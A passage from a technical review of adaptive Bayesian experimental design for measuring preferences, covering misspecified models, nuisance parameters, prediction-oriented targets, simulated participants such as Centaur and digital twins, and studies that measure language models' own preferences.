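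However, you can't tell the direction of a disagreement from its size. Suppose the true limit is £900, the best version of the model predicts £890 and is never off by more than £10 at any distance, and the fitted model predicts £1,000. The gap between the predictions is large, at £110, but one is too low and the other is too high. Tang and colleagues offer a proof that a large enough gap is sufficient, but this case is a counterexample. The third factor could still be useful for finding questions worth asking, because if two models fit the same answers but disagree about a new question, at least one of them is wrong about it.

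The researchers tested the rule in three simulations, none involving human choices. The tasks were to fit a line to a curve, to locate two sources of a signal, and to time blood samples to track a drug in the body. In the main comparisons, the rule had the lowest error in all three tasks, ahead of random questions, ordinary adaptive design and a version without the third factor. In the line-fitting task, this advantage must have come from a smaller estimation error, because the amplification term is zero there. In the other two tasks, the rule chose less representative questions than any other method, so representativeness can't explain its lower error.

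The results also depended on the settings. With λ = 1, the rule did better than random questions in the drug task but worse in the signal task. With λ = 0.25, it did worse than random questions in the drug task and in a version of the line-fitting task where the model was more badly wrong. Tang and colleagues leave the choice of settings to future work. For now, an experimenter who doesn't know how the model is wrong has no reliable way to set λ and τ, so random questions may be safer.

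### What protection costs

Most remedies spread the questions out, which wastes some of them if the model is right. For the rent example, the table shows how much information about the line's height and slope the experimenter loses compared with asking only at the two ends, and how many extra questions would make up for it. It assumes a vague prior, and in the second and third rows the remaining questions are split equally between 0 and 10 km.

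| Where the questions go | Information lost if the line is right | Extra questions to make up for it | Typical error if her limits follow the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 and 10 km | None | None | £73 |
| A quarter at 5 km | 0.21 bits | 15% | £51 |
| Half at 5 km | 0.50 bits | 41% | £34 |
| Evenly spread | 0.79 bits | 73% | £30 |

The information lost is the same for 200 questions as for 2,000, but the error from badly placed questions never goes away. A rule that forces some variety, such as reserving a quarter of the questions for the middle, gives half the improvement and loses about a quarter as much information.

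A representative design goes further and draws questions at random from the situations where the experimenter will use the estimate. The experimenter doesn't need any idea of how the model is wrong. But the design only protects predictions about those situations, so a random sample of money questions wouldn't protect predictions about food or health.

A static design, which fixes the questions in advance, helps only if its questions cover the range. For a straight line, the best static design is the same as the adaptive one, so it has the same flaw.

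A static design does have the benefit that everyone answers the same questions, so a wrong model should distort their estimates in similar ways. The woman who values A pounds at √A, for example, gets a higher k from questions about a year than from questions about 30 days. If a careless answer led an adaptive method to ask one of two such people about longer delays, the two could seem to differ in patience when they don't. But a static design gives up the reduction in questions that adaptive questioning would have brought, which was about a third in the trivia test by Gautheron and colleagues.

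A posterior check compares a person's actual answers with answers simulated from the fitted model. In the rent example, it would find nothing wrong if all the answers came from 0 and 10 km, because a straight line can pass through any two averages. The experimenter has to ask about other distances too, though not often. If the person's answers have a standard deviation of £100, asking 9 of 100 questions at 5 km would reveal a discrepancy of nearly three standard errors, while reducing the information gained by only 0.07 bits. So few questions are enough because the check only detects the fault, and the experimenter still has to find a better model. The check can also find faults only at the distances asked about, so it is safer to scatter the check questions over the whole range.

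A wider family of models can remove the fault itself. If the experimenter adds a term for curvature, the model can match the woman's limits exactly, and the most informative plan is to ask a third of the questions at each of 0, 5 and 10 km. If her limits actually lay on a straight line, the experimenter would lose 0.29 bits of information by moving a third of the questions to the middle, and some more by estimating a curvature that isn't there.

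Sloman and colleagues also suggest Gaussian processes, which are flexible curves shaped by the data, but warn that the parameters of flexible models are harder to interpret. This is a serious drawback for anyone studying general preferences. A flexible curve might accurately predict the rents she would pay without showing how much she dislikes travelling, which the experimenter would need to know to predict her choice of job.

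Assuming extra noise can require more answers than any other remedy. If the assumed standard deviation is ten times too large, narrowing the posterior to the same width takes a hundred times as many answers.

### When extreme questions expose a wrong model

Extreme questions can also reveal that a model is wrong. Valentin and colleagues point out that one way to learn which model is correct is to find situations where one of them makes an extreme prediction. They recommend examining surprising optimal designs carefully because these may reveal errors in a model. They did not test this directly, although the extreme payoffs in their bandit study produced a very different mix of strategies from the ordinary ones.

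In the earlier discounting example, the model's probability of a mistake was 12 to 16% when the choice was £60 now or £100 in 30 days, so an inconsistent answer would be unremarkable. When the choice is £585 now or £1,000 in 30 days, that probability is about one in 100 million. If a woman is asked this second question twice, and waits the first time but takes the money now the second time, the model's account of choice noise is almost certainly wrong. The £60 question might have to be repeated dozens of times before the mistakes looked too frequent to fit the model.

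But the experimenter has to look for the contradiction. Bayes' rule only compares the values of k that the model allows, and these two answers cancel out, leaving both values about equally likely. The posterior would look as if the experimenter had learned nothing, and an adaptive experiment would simply continue. The experimenter can detect the fault only by also calculating how improbable the pair of answers was under every value of k. Valentin and colleagues say that checking the model is just as important with optimised designs as with ones researchers devise by hand.

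Adaptive selection can find a fault more directly if the experimenter includes a rival model that doesn't share it. In the rent example, the questions at 0 and 10 km could never show that the straight line was wrong, because the program assumed the line and chose questions only to estimate its height and slope. The most informative way to test the line against a curve with a single bend is to ask half the questions at 5 km and a quarter at each end. Even if the experimenter kept using the line, these questions would reduce its typical error from £73 to £34.

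## Choosing what the experiment should be informative about

A better curve would fix the rent experiment, but even an experiment with a correct model may not be useful if the experimenter chooses the wrong target, meaning the quantity the program should reduce uncertainty about. The usual target is the full set of hidden parameters. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), for example, searches for the environments in which behaviour reveals most about a person's cognitive parameters. This target makes sense if the researcher wants to study the parameters themselves. If the aim is to predict what someone will do in other tasks, or to act on her behalf in them, targeting every parameter can waste much of the session.

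### A hundred trials to spend

In this invented example, the general part of a preference, g, has a variance of 1 between people, and the task-specific part, s, has a variance of 0.5. Each trial measures g + s with a noise variance of 4, and the experimenter can run 100 trials with one person.

If all the trials are in one task, the noise in their average shrinks to 4/100 = 0.04. But s is the same in every trial, so it doesn't average out, and the average differs from g with a variance of 0.54. Combining this with the prior variance of 1 leaves a variance for g of

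1 / (1/1 + 1/0.54) = 0.35

If the experimenter runs ten trials in each of ten tasks, each task's average differs from g with a variance of 0.5 + 4/10 = 0.9. Averaging over the ten tasks reduces this to 0.09, which leaves a variance for g of 0.08. Unlimited trials in one task would still leave 0.33, slightly more than the 0.32 left by nine trials in each of two tasks.

A learner that ignores s would calculate a variance of 0.04 for g after 100 trials in one task. It would calculate the same variance for any other way of dividing the trials among tasks, so it would have no basis for switching. It would predict the person's further answers in that task accurately, but its 95% intervals for g would be far too narrow, containing the true value for only about 41% of people.

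Including s in the model helps only if the experimenter also picks the right target. The table shows the variance that remains for three possible targets when the model is correct. "Behaviour" means the person's g + s in a task, excluding trial noise.

| Where the 100 trials go | General preference, g | Behaviour in the first task | Behaviour in a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the first task | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
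| Ten in each of ten tasks | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| One in each of 100 tasks | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

A program that targets behaviour in the first task would correctly run all its trials in that task, but if its target were g, it would spread them across tasks as widely as possible.

Each new task takes time for instructions and practice. If that time equals c trials, the best number of trials per task is √(c × 4 / 0.5), where 4 is the noise variance and 0.5 is the task-specific variance. With c = 8, the best design is eight trials in each of about six tasks.

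Real preferences may be less general than in this illustration. The rough shares estimated earlier for discounting imply that the task-specific variance is about 1.3 times the general variance, so spreading the trials across tasks is more important.

### When data make the estimate worse

If g is the target, s is a nuisance parameter, which affects the answers but isn't what the experimenter wants to know. Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, show that nuisance parameters can leave a learner worse off than before it collected any data. They measure what the learner really gains from a question as

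r = E[ log( p(y | θ*, d) / p(y | d) ) ]

Here θ* is the true value of the target, and the average is over the answers this particular person tends to give. By Bayes' rule, r is the average change in the log probability the learner assigns to θ*. If the model is correct, r can be negative only when there are nuisance parameters, because the learner then works out p(y | θ*, d) from its beliefs about those parameters, while the person's answers depend on the parameters' actual values. Sloman and colleagues call a negative r "negative interference".

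In the illustration, suppose a woman's g is average (0), but her s in the money task is 1.5. After 100 trials, her average reading is about 1.5. A learner that knows all the variances allows for s and estimates her g at 0.97, but the probability density it assigns to the true value of g still falls by more than half. The same calculation gives negative interference for about 16% of people when all the trials are in one task, and about 3% when they cover ten tasks.

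Sloman and colleagues looked for the effect in three simulated settings, drawing 10,000 combinations of true parameters from the learner's own prior in each.

| Setting | Target | Nuisance | Share with negative interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | One coefficient | Three other coefficients | 42% |
| Preference choices | A stable preference | How accurately the person takes in the options | 25% |
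| Flexible curve (Gaussian process) | How quickly one component of the curve varies | How quickly the other varies, and the curve itself | 58% |

The last figure is less reliable than the other two because that simulation probably had larger numerical errors. All three figures mean that the learner would misjudge many individuals at first, but not that the experiments do harm on average. The parameters came from the learner's prior, so the gains must at least balance the losses over the whole group. If the learner's beliefs about the nuisance parameters are wrong for the whole population, the experiments can do harm even on average.

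Sloman and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the effect can be arbitrarily large. In the linear model, the further the nuisance parameter is from what the learner expects, the more of its influence the learner attributes to the target. For any fixed number of trials, some distribution of nuisance parameters would mislead the learner too badly for those trials to correct the estimate.

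### The target or the nuisance

The learner can reduce the danger by finding out about the nuisance parameters, but this uses up questions. In the preference setting, the probability of a "yes" is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(ψx − θ))

The experimenter chooses x, θ is the stable preference, and ψ is the nuisance parameter. An answer is most informative about θ when x is near zero, because ψ then hardly affects it, and most informative about ψ when x is large, whether positive or negative. The total information in an answer is the information about θ plus the information about ψ once θ is known. Because a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit in total, the experimenter often has to accept less information about one parameter to get more about the other.

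A learner that targets only θ may ask questions that reveal nothing about ψ. Its mistaken belief about ψ then goes uncorrected, and the interference can grow as more answers come in. Sloman and colleagues suggest alternating between targeting θ and ψ, but leave the rule for switching to future work.

In this model, setting x to exactly zero would remove ψ from the formula and so prevent interference. Experimenters can sometimes do something similar by controlling laboratory conditions. They can't do this with s, because every question belongs to some task. But the conflict between targets is milder for s, because a trial in a new task provides information about both g and how much the person's behaviour varies between tasks.

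The analysis assumes that the experimenter knows which parameters are the target and which are nuisances, but they can't make that separation for g and s using data from a single task.

### Asking about future behaviour

Instead of deciding which parameters matter, an experimenter can target what the person will do later. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, define the expected predictive information gain as

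EPIG(d) = E[ H(y* | d*) − H(y* | d*, d, y) ]

Here d* is a future question drawn at random from those the experimenter cares about, and y* is the person's answer to it. The formula measures how much, on average, hearing the answer y to the present question d reduces uncertainty about y*.

Asking a woman to choose between £60 now and £100 in 30 days gave 0.42 bits of information about whether her discount rate was 0.01 or 0.05. The same question gives 0.21 bits about each of her future decisions if they are similar choices at £60. If the future offers are all £20 now, it gives only 0.02 bits about each decision, because she will probably wait at either discount rate.

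Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that an experiment can give unlimited information about a model and almost none about the predictions the experimenter wants to make. Their example is a flexible curve on which points far apart are almost independent. The experimenter wants to predict its height between 0 and 1 but takes 100 measurements at 100, 200 and so on up to 10,000. Each measurement gives about half a bit of information about the curve, for a total of about 50 bits, but almost none of this is about the stretch between 0 and 1. With more measurements, spaced further apart, the information about the whole curve grows without limit while the information about that stretch shrinks to zero.

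They also tested the method on classification problems, where a program chooses which examples a person should label. One test was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using a pool of images that contained all ten digits. Targeting predictions did much better than targeting the model's parameters, because targeting parameters could lead the program to request labels for digits that didn't matter. In another test, with a pool of 100,000 items, targeting parameters did worse than choosing at random, because a larger pool contains more unusual items for the program to pick. These tests didn't involve preferences, but the same problem applies when studying preferences, because a large bank of possible questions will also contain many strange ones.

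By this measure, a question is worthless exactly when none of its possible answers would change the prediction, as *When, Where, How* (2026) points out for networks that predict missing entries in tables. Choosing questions one step ahead is therefore as short-sighted here as it is with parameters. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to whole sessions. It trains a single network to choose questions and estimate the results. During a session, the experimenter can direct the network towards predictions or any of the parameter groups it was trained to target.

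Predicting behaviour is the wrong goal if the behaviour includes mistakes. A program that only had to predict a customer's orders in the canteen app would never need to change the default, but a cook who wants to know what the customer likes would need to change it.

### Ignoring differences that don't matter

A system that will act on a reward function needs to know only enough about it to act well. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, build a selection rule on this idea. The designer supplies a function f that measures how alike two reward functions are in their consequences. The program then asks the question that maximises

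E[ f(R, R′) ]

where R and R′ are two reward functions drawn independently from the posterior after the answer, and the average also covers the possible answers. Once all the remaining candidates have the same consequences, further questions have no value.

Suppose a walker loses either 2 or 6 points for each square of mud she crosses and either 20 or 60 for each square of lava, with all four combinations equally likely. On the walks that matter, she can cross either two squares of mud or one square of lava, or take a detour of eight ordinary squares at 1 point each. She should cross the mud if its penalty is 2 and avoid it if the penalty is 6, but she should avoid the lava in either case. A perfectly answered question about either penalty gives 1 bit of information about the parameters. Let f be 1 if two reward functions recommend the same routes and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.5 at the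 start, stays at 0.5 after the lava question, and rises to 1 after the mud question.

Ellis and colleagues used three versions of f. One compares the answers two reward functions predict, another compares how they rank a set of outcomes, and the third measures the distance between them, ignoring changes that never affect the best policy. They tested the rule in three settings, each time asking questions in one domain and scoring the learned reward in another.

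| Questions asked about | Reward scored on | What the reward function contained |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial items with 15 features | Items on which ten of the features had a different distribution | A weight for each feature |
| A Sawyer robot arm feeding a patient | A Jaco arm doing the same | The right position for the spoon |
| Comments in a Reddit forum for veterinary questions | Comments in a philosophy forum | Weights on readability, sentiment, relevance and so on |

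In all three, their rule did better than choosing questions by information gain about the parameters. The largest improvement they report is 85%. The version of f that matched the scoring measure usually did best, but on the Reddit comments the version based on predicted answers did best even when the score was based on rankings. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this may be because the rule chooses one question at a time, or because some versions suit some domains better.

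Part of the new rule's advantage came from evaluating f on examples from the domain where the system will operate, information the standard method didn't use. That is a good reason to use such examples when they are available, but it makes the comparison less informative about the value of ignoring harmless differences within a single domain.

Ellis and colleagues also simulated the answers, using the same reward function in both domains, which sets s to zero in the decomposition. The experiments therefore tested whether questions in one domain can identify a reward that applies in another, but not whether people have such rewards. Someone may value short sentences in advice about a sick dog and not mind long ones in philosophy.

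### Pooling tasks and people

To spread trials sensibly, an experimenter needs to know how large s tends to be, which is hard to estimate from one person's data. With ten trials in each of ten tasks, the estimate of the task-specific variance would be 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.42. With 100 people, the standard error falls to about 0.04, assuming the variance is the same for all of them.

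A pooled, or hierarchical, model therefore fits everyone's data together. It estimates the variances of g, s and the noise from the whole group, then uses them to set how much weight each person's own data gets. Suppose a woman's readings are on average 1.0 above the task averages across the ten tasks, and 2.0 above in the food task. The model estimates her g at 0.92, slightly closer to the group average than her own mean of 1.0. For the food task it predicts 1.52, which lies between her g and her mean of 2.0 in that task. For a task she has never done, it predicts 0.92, the same as her g.

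Sloman and colleagues note that in transfer learning, where a program uses data from some tasks to do better in others, the shared parameters are often the target and the task-specific ones are nuisances. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proposed a shared distribution of reward functions that works in the same way. All such models need tasks that fairly represent the family the experimenter has in mind.

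Pooling can also help choose the questions. In *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a network that can use data from earlier participants, or a prior supplied by the experimenter, when it picks questions for a new person. Such data can mislead if the new person is unlike the earlier ones, an effect known as negative transfer. The network therefore includes a filter that scores each piece of outside information against the new person's answers and discards anything scoring 0.5 or less. During training, 30% of the earlier participants had parameters unrelated to the current person's, so that the filter could learn to recognise such participants.

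On four benchmarks, reliable outside information sped up the early part of the experiment, and when the information was unreliable, the network performed about as well as a version that used none. But the filter can compare other people with the new person only on the questions she has already answered. If those questions were all about money, it will keep people who treat money as she does, even though they may treat food differently.

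### Predicting a task the model hasn't seen

Researchers usually check a choice model by predicting trials they left out when fitting it. If those trials come from the same tasks as the fitted ones, the check can't detect a model that fails to predict behaviour in other tasks. In the illustration, a learner with the correct variances and 100 trials in one task would explain 97% of the variation between people's behaviour in that task, but only 43% in a new task.

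A more demanding test leaves out a whole task:

1. Fit the model to every task except one.
2. Predict each person's choices in the remaining task without using any of her data from it.
3. Compare the errors with those from predicting that everyone behaves like the average person in that task.
4. Compare them also with the errors from a model fitted to some of her own trials in that task, which shows how much was predictable.
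5. Repeat with each task left out in turn.

With ten trials in each of ten tasks, the learner would explain 61% of the variation in a new task. Perfect knowledge of g would raise this to 67%, and the rest depends on the new task's s, which nobody has measured. A score well below 100% therefore doesn't show that the estimate of g is poor. The second comparison, in step 4, helps show how much of the shortfall comes from s.

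This test can also show that a learner is overconfident. The learner that ignores s computes a variance of 0.04, but its predictions for a new task would have an average squared error of about 1.0, roughly 25 times as large. More trials in the original task would never reveal this discrepancy.

The tasks left out have to differ from the others as much as future tasks will. Glazer and colleagues' robot arm did well when the drawer moved and badly when the task changed, so leaving out one position of the drawer would have been a poor test. The experimenter should also set aside one task until the end, because trying many models and keeping the one that best predicts the left-out tasks in effect fits the model to those tasks.

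### Knowing which future tasks count

All these methods seem to require the experimenter to know in advance which decisions the estimate will be used for. Often nobody does, and a general preference is attractive because it should apply to decisions nobody has foreseen.

Targeting the parameters has the same problem, because it also gives some differences more weight than others, but without regard to their use. In the example with the walker, it gave the penalties for lava and mud equal importance. If every conceivable task counts, there is a case for learning the whole reward function, because Amin and colleagues proved that only a constant can then be ignored. But few people will face every conceivable task, and the number of questions needed grows with the number of parameters.

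The experimenter also needs less knowledge than the objection suggests. Predictive information gain requires a sample of future questions but not their answers, so a list of decisions from people's diaries might be enough. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that their method kept most of its advantage when they used the pool of available images in place of the true targets. This is only partly reassuring, because the pool contained the digits that mattered. If an experimenter uses a pool that contains only questions about money, the experiment will be designed to predict only answers to questions about money.

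A rough guess about which tasks later decisions will involve can be enough to choose a good compromise. In the illustration, suppose the experimenter doesn't know whether later decisions will resemble the first task or a new one. Running 50 trials in the first task and five in each of ten others leaves a variance of 0.07 for behaviour in the first task and 0.60 for behaviour in a new one. Of the two simpler plans, running all the trials in the first task gives the lower variance for that task, 0.04, and running ten in each of ten tasks gives the lower variance for a new one, 0.58. The compromise has a lower expected error than either plan if the probability that a later decision falls in a new task is between about 11% and 93%.

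The objection is strongest for kinds of task unlike any in the experiment. If s has a variance of 2 in some unfamiliar area of life, rather than 0.5, the error there will be above 2 however the experimenter divides the hundred trials among familiar tasks. Only observations from that area, or from similar people who have already faced it, could reduce that error much.

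## What simulated participants can and cannot show

Giving the same people many tasks is slow and expensive, which is one reason researchers use programs as simulated participants. They use them to check a method against known answers and to stand in for people they haven't recruited. When the program is a language model, they can also try to infer the model's own preferences.

### Recovering known parameters

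Parameter recovery tests whether an experiment and its analysis return the right parameters when the researcher knows what they are:

1. Draw parameter values from the range expected in real participants.
2. Use the choice model to generate responses to the planned questions, with the planned number of trials.
3. Estimate the parameters from these responses alone.
4. Repeat this for several hundred simulated participants and compare the estimates with the true values. Look for errors that go in one direction, and for parameters whose errors rise and fall together.
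5. If the estimates are poor, change the questions, add trials or simplify the model, and start again.

It also helps to check that the parameters affect behaviour, because if two settings produce the same behaviour, no analysis can tell them apart. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins ran a learning model 100 times at each setting to see how the learning rate and choice noise changed its performance early and late in a game.

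The score in step 4 depends partly on how much the simulated participants vary. Suppose the estimates of ln k have a typical error of 0.5. If the researcher draws true values with a standard deviation of 2, those values account for 94% of the variance in the estimates. If real people's values have a standard deviation of only 0.7, they account for 66%, even with the same questions and the same typical error.

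Accurately recovering the parameters of simulated participants shows that the method works for people who follow the choice model. It doesn't reveal the errors that arise when people don't follow it. For example, the same analysis would estimate k at more than twice its true value for a participant who values A pounds at √A. Researchers can look for such errors by generating responses from one model and fitting another, but this only covers errors they have thought of. Recovery also can't show that people have general preferences, because the programmer decides whether a simulated participant has the same k for money and food.

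### A policy trained on simulated users

Simulated participants can also teach a program which questions to ask, as in deep adaptive design. Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2023) did this for people selecting targets on a screen, in *Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing*. They first trained a neural network to behave like any user in a large imagined population, given that user's parameters, such as how far eye movements tend to miss their aim. They then trained a second network, the Analyst, on users from this population. The Analyst set the distance and size of each target, observed the result and estimated the user's parameters. It was rewarded more for estimates closer to the true values, so it didn't need to calculate expected information gain.

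Training the Analyst took three to nine hours on a laptop, after which it could choose the next target in milliseconds. The table shows how well it recovered the parameters of new simulated users in the first two studies, with only four targets per user.

| What the Analyst observed | Parameter | R² between true and estimated values |
|---|---|---|
| Total movement time and final position | Movement noise, when the user sees well | 0.80 |
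| The same | Movement noise, when the user sees less well | 0.77 |
| The same | Movement noise, when the user sees poorly | 0.54 |
| Every point the user looked at | Visual noise | 0.76 |
| The same | Eye-movement noise | 0.84 |
| The same | Fixed time cost of each movement | 0.99 |

The third study added a parameter for how much users cared about hitting the target. Users could press a key at any moment to finish, so they could trade accuracy for speed. The Analyst estimated this parameter worst of the four it was inferring. One likely reason is that a user who presses too early and misses may care mostly about speed or may have misjudged where the target was, so two parameters could explain the same miss.

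Chosen targets led to better estimates than random ones in all three studies. In a separate test that involved locating the midpoint of a logistic curve, the average squared error was 2.0 with adaptive questions, 6.3 with a plan that ignored the answers, and 14.4 with random questions.

All of these users were simulated, and Keurulainen and colleagues say that testing the method on humans is perhaps the most important next step. The Analyst would still give a full set of estimates for someone who behaves unlike anyone in the simulated population. Because it returns single values rather than a posterior, there would be no wide margin of error to warn that those estimates might be unreliable.

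### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Training a program on people's choices should make it a more realistic simulated participant. Binz and colleagues, who presented Centaur in *Nature* in 2025, built it by further training a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on a dataset called Psych-101. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *AI that thinks like us*, the dataset contains more than ten million decisions by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, all described in text. Centaur reads a transcript of a person's session so far and gives a probability for each possible next choice.

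The model predicted the choices of people whose data it was not trained on better than existing cognitive models did in 159 of the 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues found that its predictions also carried over to a familiar task with a new cover story, a game with three options after training on only two, and logical reasoning, which was not in the training data.

A model can predict people's choices well without behaving like a person. Suppose someone picks option 1 for 55 trials and option 2 for the next 45, because the better option changed halfway through. A rule that predicts she will repeat her last choice is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. But if the rule plays the game by itself, it repeats its first choice on every trial, whatever the rewards. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) therefore tested Centaur both on predicting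 people's choices and on playing by itself.

| Task | Predicting the next choice | Playing by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Two options whose rewards swap halfway | Better than Llama | Weak adjustment after the swap, and none in some runs |
| Two options, with one or six free choices left | About as good as a specialised model | No sign of people's tendency to explore more when more choices remain |
| Sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes (not in its training data) | Worse than a specialised model | Many more errors than people make |

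The evidence is stronger for some tasks than others. In the first task, the choices to be predicted came from a simulated learner rather than from people, and the prediction test in the second used only six participants. But the failure in the second task is serious for anyone who wants to design experiments with Centaur. People respond to the number of free choices, which is part of the design, so a simulated participant that doesn't would produce the wrong score for every design that varies this number.

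Other critics tested Centaur on tasks further from its training data. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven, and could respond in a millisecond when prompted, as O'Grady (2025) reported for *Science*. The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* still calls Psych-101 a valuable resource.

A separate criticism is that Centaur doesn't explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (Pirolli, 2025) describes it as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs doesn't show that the model processes information as people do. These objections matter for psychological theory, but an experimenter who only wants to try out a design doesn't need an explanation. Namazova and colleagues make this point with AlphaFold, which predicts the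 shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

Binz and colleagues called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition in their first draft, but made a weaker claim in the published paper. Binz suggests using Centaur to develop experiments on a computer before running them with people. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more favourable to Centaur than the critics are. It says the choices Centaur generates are often hard to tell from human ones, but still recommends continually calibrating any such simulator against new human data.

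### General traits or regularities of experiments

Centaur could predict a person's next choice well for two reasons. It may have learned how people differ in general, so that it can use someone's caution in one task to help predict her behaviour in another. Or it may have learned what people usually do in each kind of experiment, and then infer the individual's habits from her choices earlier in the same session. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) goes further and argues that Centaur is doing a single task, continuing a story about a participant, rather than taking part in 160 different ones.

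The tests on new tasks don't distinguish between these explanations, because a model can predict average behaviour in an unfamiliar task without any information about the individual. The training data may not help much either. Ten million decisions by 60,000 people is about 170 per person, roughly one session's worth. If most of them took part in only one experiment, the data contain little information about how a person's behaviour in one task relates to their behaviour in another.

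A researcher could test this by giving Centaur a person's transcript from one task and having it predict her choices in another, then repeating the test with a stranger's transcript. How much better her own transcript predicts her choices would measure how much Centaur has learned about general traits. If it predicts them no better, Centaur isn't using anything general about her. Any improvement would be limited by how consistent people are across tasks, since estimates from a person's behaviour in one task carry over poorly to many others.

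### Comparing digital twins with their originals

A digital twin is a language model that is given information about one real person and then answers as that person. Researchers can therefore compare the twin's answers directly with the person's own.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) includes a questionnaire on quantitative intuition, on which the digital twins' answers correlated moderately (about 0.46) with those of the people they simulated. But the twins did badly on questions about what people would do in a concrete situation. On one such question, all but one of the twins chose to make a rough estimate, the recommended answer, while only 59% of the people did. Because the twins' answers were nearly all the same, they can't show which people would answer differently. The people's answers have an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the twins' answers can account for at most 0.01 bits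 of that.

Average error can hide this problem. Suppose people's scores on a trait have a standard deviation of 1. A program that gives everyone the average score has a typical error of 1 and provides no information about individuals. A twin whose scores vary as much as people's and correlate with them at 0.3 provides some information, but its typical error is 1.18. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models can predict personality scores from what people write. It found that many models with a low average error predicted scores close to the population average. GPT-4 gave the best evidence of individual prediction, but only for some traits.

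Correlations can also mislead, depending on what is correlated. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separates two kinds. The first is calculated across people for a single question, and measures whether the people who score high have twins who score high. The second is calculated across questions for a single person, and measures whether the twin reproduces her pattern of answers. Only the first shows whether twins capture differences between people. A twin can do well on the second without any information about the person, because almost everyone agrees with some statements more than others.

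Simulated preferences also depend on which language model generates them. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, used nine models to generate preferences about flights, restaurants and products. Each model's results were stable when the wording or order changed, but results differed widely between models, even for the most popular options. A researcher who used only one model could mistake stable results for accurate ones.

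### Language models as participants

Researchers who want to know what a language model itself prefers don't have to match it to a person. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied 23 models with a list of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it preferred, and usually repeated each question ten times in both orders. They then fitted a choice model that gives each outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

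P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which turns the difference into a probability much as the logistic rule does. To ask fewer questions, the program chose pairs adaptively, favouring outcomes with similar estimated utilities that it had compared least often. This was more accurate than choosing the same number of pairs at random.

The larger models were consistent in their preferences. The largest formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, while random answers would do so in a quarter of them. Mazeika and colleagues also estimated exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome a model would give up for another. They report that GPT-4o traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When it chose between $1,000 now and other sums later, the hyperbolic formula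 fitted its answers better than an exponential one.

They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. As evidence that the utilities are robust, they report high correlations when they translated the questions into six other languages, changed the labels or phrasing, or put unrelated software logs before the question.

### An answer that depends on the order

Even the most capable models sometimes chose "A" whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question forces a choice. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50% preference, and the fitted utilities then predict the model's other choices much better.

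But a preference for the first option, like the pull of a default, would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model prefers x to y by t = 1 in the canteen formula and the pull of first place is b = 3. It picks x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% when x comes second. The average is 55%, which looks like near indifference, but without the pull it would pick x 73% of the time. A simple test is to ask about more amounts. If GPT-4o also answers "A" in both orders at $2,500 and at $3,500, it can't be indifferent at both amounts, assuming it prefers more money to less.

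Response biases can also carry over from one set of questions to another. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compared 50 ways of asking which of two names, cities or numbers a model prefers. A wording that favoured the first option for names tended to favour it for cities too, so an analysis that ignored order could mistake this bias for a consistent preference. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers trained models on different mixtures of opinions and measured how their values changed. Reversing the order of the answers usually reversed the direction of the change, apparently because the models had learned to prefer certain labels.

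### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether a model has a single set of preferences. They asked seven language models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might hit. If a model usually picks A over B and B over C, their test requires it to pick A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. Any model with one ranking and equal noise for every outcome meets this requirement. The language models violated it significantly, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

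These violations don't refute the utilities in *Utility Engineering*, because its choice model allows some options to have noisier utilities than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 5, 0.5 and 0.5. Then A beats B 58% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C 65% of the time. However, Chawla and colleagues also found a cycle, which no single set of average utilities can produce, however unequal the noise. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

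One explanation is that a model has several rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The exact number of rankings is less certain, because in parameter recovery tests the estimation method worked well with up to four rankings but got worse with five, and four of the results imply at least five.

### Changing the task

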